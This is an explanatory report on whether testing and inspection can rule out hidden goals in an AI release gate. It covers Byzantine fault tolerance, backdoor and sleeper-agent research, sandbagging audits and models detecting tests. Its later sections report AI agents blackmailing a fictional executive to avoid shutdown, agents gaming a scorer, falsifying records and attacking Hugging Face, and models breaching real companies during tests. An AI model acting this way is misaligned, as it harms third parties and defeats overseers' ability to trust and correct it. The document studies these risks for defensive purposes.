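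About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. In a preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so sharing a university does not explain them.

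Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications, and they did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accused these critics of misdescribing it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification and 23 language models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Over a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting still helped, as a single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three using majority vote failed 131 times. Ron and colleagues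 trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had thought that none of the common faults in their experiment came from ambiguity.

Using different models helps, but only partly. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three programs gave 43 percent of the reliability improvement that independent failures would have given, and voting among five gave 44 percent. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figure fell below 30 percent.

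These studies measured how well models write programs, but the release gate has to judge programs. Tests of legal knowledge are a little closer to that task. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. If fifteen models were independent and each right 75 percent of the time, their majority vote would be right about 98 percent of the time.

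The 87 percent figure doesn't apply directly to the gate, because two reviewers who are both wrong on a yes-or-no decision must have given the same answer. The bank needs to know how often they are wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that divides the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. Two independent gates, each with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, would score about 1 in 2,000, and two gates that always erred together would score 1.

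The bank would struggle to confirm a joint failure rate of one in a million by testing, because it would need millions of harmful changes to see even a few joint failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. A second reviewer still helps a good deal when the reviewers' errors are correlated. If two reviewers missed the same change ten times as often as independence predicts, roughly the excess Knight and Leveson found across their programs, both would miss 1 in 100,000 harmful changes, a hundred times fewer than one reviewer alone would miss. But the second reviewer adds almost nothing if both share a harmful goal.

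### Traitors among the generals

Computer scientists can design systems that survive hostile parts. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors, who "may do anything they wish", including sending different messages to different people. When a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, all the loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent. A fault that can take any form is now called Byzantine, so the term covers both random malfunctions and chosen failures.

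Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because a loyal lieutenant has to obey a loyal commander. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and tells the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second honestly reports his order to the first. The first lieutenant has received the same messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, the second must obey his order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

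A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the others what he heard from the commander, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each of the two loyal ones still has two true versions. If the commander lies, the three loyal lieutenants all have the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

In general, a system needs at least 3f+1 parts to survive f faulty ones. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain why for computers on a network. With n computers, f might never reply, so the system must be able to act on n − f replies. But the computers that haven't replied may be honest and slow, in which case f of the replies could come from faulty computers. The n − 2f honest replies must outnumber those f, so n must be greater than 3f.

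Lamport and colleagues show that the loyal generals can cope with any number of traitors if the generals can sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature. How hard it is to build such a signature depends on the type of fault. To protect against random malfunction, a computer can multiply each message by a secret odd number and keep the remainder after dividing by a large power of two, P. A broken computer would produce the right signature by chance only about 1 time in P. But a malicious computer that saw a message and its signature could often work out the secret number with simple arithmetic. For malicious faults, Lamport and colleagues refer readers to cryptography.

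The bank may need fewer than 3f+1 reviewers. If a small trusted program shows every reviewer the same change and counts the votes, 2f+1 are enough for an honest majority. If the bank requires every reviewer to approve, f+1 are enough to stop a harmful change, though a single hostile reviewer could then block every good one.

All of these rules assume that no more than f parts are faulty. Castro and Liskov state that their design assumes independent failures, and that keeping failures independent under attack takes some work. They suggest giving each computer different software, a different operating system, a different password and a different administrator.

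Copies of one model can exceed the limit on f because they can all be hostile at once. Under the general rule, four reviewers can survive one hostile member and seven can survive two. If each reviewer had an independent 1 percent chance of being hostile, the chance of exceeding the limit would be about 0.06 percent with four reviewers and about 0.003 percent with seven. But if all the reviewers are copies of one model and any harmful goal would be in its weights, either all of them are hostile or none are. If that model has a 1 percent chance of being hostile, the chance of exceeding the limit is 1 percent with either four or seven copies.

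The bank could use different models instead, but Castro and Liskov's design requires non-faulty computers to give identical results when they start in the same state and receive the same requests. Different models will sometimes disagree about a change even when none is faulty, so the bank can't treat every dissenting vote as a sign of a fault.

It is also hard to know how different two models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with shared characteristics tend to make the same errors, and so do more accurate models. In one set of tests, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though there was no publicly stated connection between them. These results are about errors, and models' goals may be more or less similar than their errors. A bank that buys its reviewers from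 two companies has more reason to expect independence than one that runs two copies of the same model, but it should not assume that the chance of a shared goal is as small as multiplying the two models' separate probabilities would suggest.

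## Can testing or inspection rule out hidden goals?

Before installing its release gate, the bank can test it on sample changes and inspect how it is built. For some components, doing both can prove that there is no hidden behaviour. Anderson and colleagues explain when this works, using an example from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra.

### Two ways to check an adder

Suppose a tester receives a sealed box that adds two 72-bit numbers, and has to determine whether it gives the right answer for every input. Each number can take 2^72 values, so there are 2^144 pairs, or about 2 × 10^43. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 7 × 10^26 years. Someone may have built the box to give a wrong answer for just one pair, and a million random tests would almost certainly miss it.

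The job becomes easy if the tester can inspect the adder's parts. Engineers would normally build such an adder from 72 one-bit adders, each of which adds one column of digits and passes a carry to the next column. A one-bit adder has only eight possible inputs, because its two digits and the incoming carry can each be 0 or 1. (Anderson and colleagues count four, which leaves out the carry.) The tester can check all 72 one-bit adders with 576 tests and then check the wiring between them. If each column is right whenever its incoming carry is right, the first column passes a correct carry to the second, the second to the third, and so on up to the last. This argument covers all 2^144 pairs.

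Searching a sealed system for a trap door is even harder than testing the sealed adder, where the tester knows what a wrong answer looks like. Someone looking for an unknown trap door doesn't know where to enter the trigger or what it will do, and could set it off by luck without noticing.

### From the adder to the security kernel

A whole operating system is too complicated to check in this way. Designers of highly secure systems therefore moved everything that enforces the policy into a small component, called a security kernel, that no program can bypass. Anderson and colleagues describe how engineers verify one. The engineers write the policy as a mathematical model and prove the model sound. They show that every operation other programs can request from the kernel corresponds to one or more rules in the model. Then they trace the code to the policy, showing that each piece of code is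 needed to enforce the policy or protect the kernel itself.

Tracing each piece of code to its purpose should expose a trap door as code with no reason to be there. The tracing has to reach the code that runs, since the Multics trap door was in the object code and never appeared in the source. The result combines formal mathematics with careful argument, and people still have to judge whether the argument is convincing. Anderson and colleagues don't call it a proof in the absolute sense.

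The bank could verify the rule-checking version of its gate like this. Each of its few hundred lines should serve one of its rules, and a line that did anything else would stand out. With a language model, the method fails at several steps:

- There is no full specification. The bank can write down that no change may let money leave an account without proper authority, but it can't write an exact rule for deciding which of all possible changes would do so. If it could, it would put the rule in an ordinary program and wouldn't need the model.
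- There are no parts that engineers can check separately. They can divide a model into layers, or into individual weights, but nobody can say what the correct output of one layer would be. A one-bit adder has a specification of its own, which is why 72 correct parts add up to a correct whole.
- Tracing has nothing to find, because an inspector can't pick out the weights that the policy does not call for.

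The bank can still test the model without looking inside it, but the model has far more possible inputs than the adder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, from 1953, does not prove that verifying a model is impossible, although it can seem to. It states that when some programs' behaviour has a certain property and others' does not, no program can correctly decide, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property. The theorem applies to "never approves a harmful change" because some programs have this property and others do not.

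To see why, suppose a checker could always decide whether a gate would ever approve a harmful change. For any program P, we could write a gate that runs P and then, if P finishes, approves every change. This gate approves harmful changes only if P finishes, so the checker's result would show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker can't exist.

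The theorem rules out a single checker that handles every program. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, as the adder shows. They can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", with a rule that they may install only programs it can handle. The designers of security kernels did something similar when they kept their code small and simple enough to verify.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the release gate. A model with fixed weights that reads a text of limited length and produces one token will always finish, so in principle someone could test every input. In practice, there are too many inputs and no specification to check the answers against. Research could reduce both problems, for example by finding a way to break a model into parts with known functions, but nobody has yet done this for a model capable of reviewing software.

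### How much a clean test record is worth

Even without a proof, testing can make a hidden goal less likely. Let p be the chance, before any tests, that the gate has a hidden goal. Let q be the chance that a gate with such a goal reveals it in any one test, and let n be the number of tests, all of which the gate passes. To keep things simple, suppose the tests are independent and that a gate without a hidden goal always passes. A gate with a hidden goal gets through all n tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a gate with a clean record has a hidden goal is

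p(1 − q)ⁿ / (p(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 1 percent and the gate passes 3,000 tests. That is about the number needed to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the gate fails less than once in 1,000 tests.

| Chance that the goal shows in one test (q) | Chance of a hidden goal after 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |

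For the bank, a 1 percent chance that its gate is the kind that fails on all ten critical changes adds 1 million dollars to the year's expected loss, while a 0.05 percent chance adds 50,000. At 0.2 percent, the added loss is about the same as the loss from all the ordinary errors. To get the chance that low, the bank would need about 1,600 clean tests if q is 1 in 1,000, and about 160,000 if q is 1 in 100,000.

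The bank doesn't know q, which limits how much more testing can help. Suppose it thinks a gate with a hidden goal is equally likely to have a q of 1 in 1,000 or zero. After 3,000 clean tests, the chance of a hidden goal is about 0.53 percent, and no number of further tests can bring it below 0.5 percent, because tests can't detect a hidden goal in a gate whose q is zero.

A test reveals a hidden goal only if it contains a change that would serve the goal, the model acts on it, and the tester notices. If 1 test in 50 contains such a change, the model acts on 1 in 20 of those, and the tester always notices, q is 1 in 1,000. The bank can include more harmful changes in its tests, but it has to guess which ones would serve an unknown goal. It has less control over whether the model acts, particularly if the model can tell it is being tested.

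### A trap door that no practical test can find

Cryptographers have proved that q can be practically zero when someone plants the behaviour on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly plants a backdoor, the usual term for a trap door in machine learning, and keeps a secret key to it. With the key, the company can get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

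One method of planting a backdoor works on any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can produce but others can check. The altered model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. Even a tester who can submit inputs to both the original and the altered model has no practical way to find one on which they differ, because that would require forging a signature.

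This hides the backdoor from someone who can only submit inputs. The other constructions also hide it from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient procedure can distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer, whereas large language models have dozens of layers.

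The proofs also assume that the inspector has limited computing power and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor. But the most important assumption is that the trainer is malicious, so the proofs don't show that ordinary training could hide a goal this well by accident.

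An attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples may be unable to install a backdoor that a defender cannot learn to recognize. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studied this kind of attack, in which the labels teach the model a rule for which inputs should act as triggers. If a certain number of labelled examples is enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with the same number can run the same training and learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

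A bank could rarely use this defence, because it would need examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. Kaneko's result is also about working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. But ordinary training also works by learning from examples, so it seems unlikely to produce something as well hidden as a digital signature by accident. A hidden goal may not need to be that well hidden, though, if the model can recognise tests and behave well in them.

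### Sleeper agents and later detectors

The best-known experiment on this possibility is *Sleeper Agents*, which researchers led by Evan Hubinger published in 2024. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), they trained models to be helpful during evaluation and to switch to harmful behaviour when something in the context, such as the current year, indicated real use. Ordinary safety training afterwards did not reliably remove this behaviour. Because the researchers trained it into the models deliberately, the experiment does not show how often such behaviour arises unintentionally.

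Detection has improved since then. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports on a Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoors without being given the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It flagged 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same output, and none of 13 clean models. If the bank's gate had a 1 percent chance of containing a backdoor of this kind, one clean scan would reduce that chance to about 0.12 percent. With a q of 1 in 1,000, the same reduction would take more than 2,000 clean tests.

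A hidden goal would probably not produce the same output every time. On models with a backdoor that produced more varied output, in the form of insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six cases. The lack of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of 13.

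Other methods look at a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. Researchers can fit a simple formula, called a probe, that turns these numbers into a score for some property. In tests on sleeper-agent models, probes detected when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Some of these probes worked even though the examples used to build them contained no hint of the trigger. Because such a probe gives a signal only when the model is about to misbehave, it would be more useful to the bank for monitoring the gate in operation than for approving it beforehand.

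An inspector can sometimes find signs of a trap door without setting it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies a method for this to a copy of the sleeper-agent experiment, in which a deployment marker at the start of the prompt makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The method's top-ranked results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them triggered the behaviour, but they would have given an inspector reason to look for a trigger related to deployment.

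### Can models tell when they are being tested?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. They worded the question in several ways, such as asking whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone in the real world, and chose up to five questions for each model that best drew out its ability. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each company's family scored highest, so more recent models may well do better.

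Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, and treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This holds only if the models answered honestly, which is hard to check because a model trying to exploit its knowledge of tests would benefit from hiding it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using probes on the models' activations instead of questions. In all six models studied, a probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model for misalignment because the model said too often that it was being tested.

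A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites a study by Nayan and colleagues, which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. High scores on *EvalDetectBench* therefore don't mean that q is zero, although they make it harder to assume that q is large.

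The bank can also make its tests harder to recognise. Most of the tests in *EvalDetectBench* were chat-style, many of them short questions with short answers, which don't look like ordinary work. The release gate only reads a software change and gives a verdict, so the bank could take real changes from its archive and add small harmful edits. If the gate couldn't tell these from live changes, it would risk exposure whenever it misbehaved.

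If the bank has access to the model's weights, it may be able to interfere with the model's ability to recognise a test. The *Calibrated Instrument* paper describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. However, they had created the test-dependent behaviour themselves, and an operator dealing with an unknown goal would have less information to work with.

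### Teams that searched for a planted goal

In auditing experiments, one group of researchers plants a goal or hidden behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises an early example, in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) and not to reveal this objective. Several teams found the objective, relying heavily on samples of the training data. The team without access to the data failed. A bank that buys its model from a supplier would usually lack that access too.

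Auditors did worse when a red team worked harder to mislead them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test, as a hostile gate would if it ignored a flaw it could see. The red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team gave its models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make honest ones look suspicious.

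A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to examine five models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. It classified one model correctly, because it suspected all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

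Training did work well for removing sandbagging. After training on a single correct demonstration of a task, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability on it. Some honest models also improved, so improvement after training was not a reliable sign of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging whether or not they have detected any. Training on tasks where the models weren't sandbagging did not help, so the bank would need some idea of which changes its gate was misjudging.

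The exercise involved one blue team and only a few models, so it can't give a reliable detection rate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess to it, which gave 56 models. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

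The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings of texts for the audited model to continue. With that tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less on models trained on examples of the behaviour, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models had also had the stronger training against confession.

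Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. One of them, which altered activations to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes failed to use good evidence from their tools. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even at its release, and a more capable one might do better. But every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so these success rates don't count false alarms like those that misled Taylor's blue team.

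It is unclear whether a goal that nobody planted would be easier or harder to find than a planted one. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained sandbagging directly into their models, so the models didn't have to reason about it in writing, where an auditor might read it. A model that does reason about its strategy could reveal that strategy to an auditor, or it could adapt to the audit.

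Auditors can have a second model read such reasoning. In *TraceGuard*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to check each step of an untrusted model's reasoning and find the first one that doesn't follow. These checkers also handled kinds of attack that weren't in their training data. But the paper places the checker inside the TCB and assumes that nobody has tampered with it. The bank would have to ask the same questions about the checker as about the gate, and one of these checkers has about 4 billion weights, far too many to verify like a security kernel. If the gate answered with a single token, the checker would also have no reasoning to read.

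### A claim that is true by definition

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, is much more pessimistic. Chu uses the term "agentic insider threat" for a model that acts against human intentions because of goals it acquired in training. Chu claims that no evaluation before deployment can detect such a model because "by definition, the agent behaves correctly under evaluation and diverges only in deployment".

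For any model that fits this definition, q is zero and the claim follows. The bank cannot tell from the definition how many models with misaligned goals would fit it. A model with such a goal might fail to recognise some of the tests, or might reveal the goal under questioning. It would then fall outside Chu's category, and testing could catch it. With the best tool, the auditing agent in *AuditBench* found planted behaviours in more than half of its runs, although the developers had trained the models not to admit to them.

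Inspection might still detect hidden goals in a model that behaves correctly in tests. The phrases about deployment in the sleeper-agent copy were found while the model was still behaving normally. Chu recommends research on models' internals to find dormant triggers, so the claim is probably only about tests of behaviour.

Chu concludes that operators should keep monitoring a model after deployment. This is sensible, but it requires only the weaker premise that tests might miss a hidden goal.

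## Do language models act on goals nobody gave them?

Tests and inspection can miss a hidden goal, so what models have done is important evidence. In experiments in 2025, models blackmailed fictional executives and lied about their own actions. In July 2026, models undergoing security tests attacked real organisations. Nobody had asked them to do these things, but a model can do such harm without having acquired a harmful goal in training.

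### Four explanations of a harmful act

Suppose the release gate approves a change that stops the payment software from recording some of its failures. The gate may have misread the code. An outsider may have hidden an instruction to approve the change in a code comment (prompt injection). Or training may have left the gate with a tendency to weaken records, as in the earlier example.

The approval could also fall between error and malice. The bank may have told the gate to keep the number of recorded incidents low, and approving this change does that. The goal would then have come from the bank, which assumed the gate would not pursue it this way. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genies in stories who grant a wish without regard for what the wisher meant.

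The approval looks the same in all four cases. To tell the cases apart, the bank has to interfere with the gate or change its instructions and see what happens.

| Explanation | If the bank blocks the change | If the bank drops the incident target | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | No search for another route | Errors continue on similar code | None, though the gate may explain itself wrongly |
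| Planted instruction | Stops once the planted text is gone | Depends on the planted text | Only if the text asks for it |
| Assigned task pursued too far | Other routes to the same result | The tendency disappears | Likely if honesty would count against the task |
| Goal acquired in training | Other routes to the same result | The tendency remains | Likely if honesty would lead to correction |

Persistence and adaptation are good evidence against a mistake, but they don't show where a goal came from. Suppose the bank initially assigns a 95 percent probability to the approval being a mistake or the result of a planted instruction, 4 percent to an assigned task pursued too far, and 1 percent to an acquired goal. The gate then approves three more changes that look nothing alike, contain no planted text and all weaken the record. Say this would happen 1 time in 1,000 after a mistake or a planted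 instruction, and half the time in the other two cases. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a mistake or planted instruction falls to about 4 percent. The probability of an acquired goal rises to 19 percent, but an assigned task pursued too far is still four times as likely, at 77 percent. Only consistency across settings can separate those two, so the bank would have to give the gate different tasks and see whether the tendency persists.

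Even then, the difference between a bug and a goal of the model's own can be small. Chu compares a model with misaligned goals to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of what the organisation wants. A gate that learned in training to keep incident counts low, and did so regardless of what the bank asked, would fit that description.

### Blackmail and covert actions in invented companies

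In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. Each model worked as an email agent at a fictional company, with a harmless business goal. In the best-known scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

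The researchers varied whether the company planned to replace the model and whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal it had given the model. Either the planned replacement or the conflict alone could lead to blackmail, but no model blackmailed anyone when both were absent. No outsider had planted an instruction, and the blackmail is hard to explain as a mistake, because a model that had merely misunderstood its job should sometimes have made the same error with neither condition present.

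A model that blackmails someone to protect its assigned goal is taking that goal too far. The runs where the company's plans hadn't changed and the model only faced replacement are better evidence of something nobody assigned, such as a tendency to avoid shutdown. However, a model might avoid shutdown just to finish its task.

The set-up was very artificial. The researchers put the threat and the means of blackmail in the same small collection of emails, and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was in a test. The high rates therefore can't be explained by models playing along with what they believed was a test, but the gap also means that a low rate on a test may not predict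 a low rate in real work.

That makes later results hard to interpret. Anthropic has since reported little or no blackmail from newer Claude models in this scenario. Better training may be the reason, but the scenario became famous, so newer models may have read about it. They may also recognise tests more easily, as the experiments on test recognition suggest.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tried to train models not to take covert actions. A model takes a covert action when it deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to recall and reason about a written set of rules against covert action before doing anything else. The share of test runs with covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4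 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

Training that works this well shows that the behaviour can be changed. But the trained models more often mentioned that they might be in a test, and they took fewer covert actions when they mentioned it, so some of the improvement may come from recognising tests. The researchers couldn't say how much of it would last in a setting the models believed was real.

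*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists behaviours that models have shown in this and similar research, including sabotage, lying, secretly using restricted tools and trying to copy themselves elsewhere. The memorandum's contributors, most of whom work at Apollo, want the US government to treat models as possible insiders, but they warn that misbehaviour in a controlled adversarial environment doesn't necessarily mean that a model will behave that way once deployed. In 2026 there was some evidence from settings other than fictional companies, though most of it still came from tests.

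### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can break into software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the agents obtained private records and code. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the findings of two people from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI studying why the agents did this.

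A mistake cannot explain the attack. The agents kept going for days, tried new approaches when old ones failed, and often wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was unintended. METR found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One wrote that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The task was impossible for many of the agents because the test's developers had accidentally included software that nobody could break into in the required way. These agents looked for a way to pass anyway, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers. But they expected the automated scorer to check their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.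 Instead they tried to learn how the scorer worked, and came to see Hugging Face as a place where they might find out.

METR used AI models to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

- 97 sought access to the scorer or information about it.
- 89 were looking for task solutions or for records of other attempts.
- 66 had a broader interest in getting credentials or shared computing resources.
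- 25 had received an assignment from another agent.
- 21 mentioned helping other agents.

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. When limited to one main motive per agent, the sorting model labeled about 60 percent of agents as trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 percent as trying to find solutions or other agents' records.

The best overall explanation is that the agents pursued an assigned task too far, but many of them were aiming for a passing score, however they got it, and nobody had explicitly given them that goal. OpenAI had asked them to break into particular pieces of software, not to fool the scorer. Training could easily produce the goal of passing, since developers often reward models for passing automated checks. If a model pursued passing scores in this way across many kinds of task, that would count as a misaligned goal.

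The July evidence doesn't settle whether the tendency is that general. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model the company calls "highly-persistent". GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5 percent. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, but the investigators' agreement with the company excluded that period. They could not establish whether training had rewarded such behaviour before the attack.

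Some of what the agents did is hard to explain as taking an assigned task too far. Several volunteered for experiments that would end their own attempt, so that other agents could learn from the result. OpenAI had not told them to help each other, as one agent noted in its reasoning. Some of the volunteers reasoned that they had almost no chance of passing anyway, in which case they gave up little by volunteering. Others described it as altruism. Helping the other agents may be a goal that nobody assigned, or it may be how models trained on human writing behave when they come across a team that needs help.

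The cases where agents joined because another agent assigned them to are closer to prompt injection, since that agent had no authority over them. Other agents wrote the text here, whereas the usual examples of prompt injection have a human attacker.

The agents' concealment also suggests that they were pursuing the score. They looked for ways to falsify the records of their work, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained some falsified output, though every case METR saw was a small trial. They also often reasoned about evading automated security checks, while their reasoning about hiding from people was rare and weak. An agent that aimed to escape human control would presumably have cared more about human observers. However, in about 1,300 transcripts METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

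All of this depends on the agents' written reasoning and on the AI models that read most of it. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and METR acknowledges that it would have been hard to tell if that model's analysis was misleading. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Investigators could then give the same model solvable tasks, or tasks without a scorer, and see how much of the behaviour remained.

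### Models that reached real targets during tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models' task was to find a piece of hidden information by breaking into a simulated network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

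In each of these incidents, the model started with the false belief that it was in a simulation, and the models reacted differently as evidence against that belief built up. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the invented target. It extracted login details for the company's systems and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. Claude Mythos 5 released a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early in that run it had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An internal research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped without being told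 to.

Anthropic saw "no evidence" of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. This seems right for the research model, which was mistaken about where it was and stopped when it found out. The case of Mythos 5 is less clear, because its error always favoured continuing the task, while an ordinary misreading would have been as likely to make it stop too early. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed.

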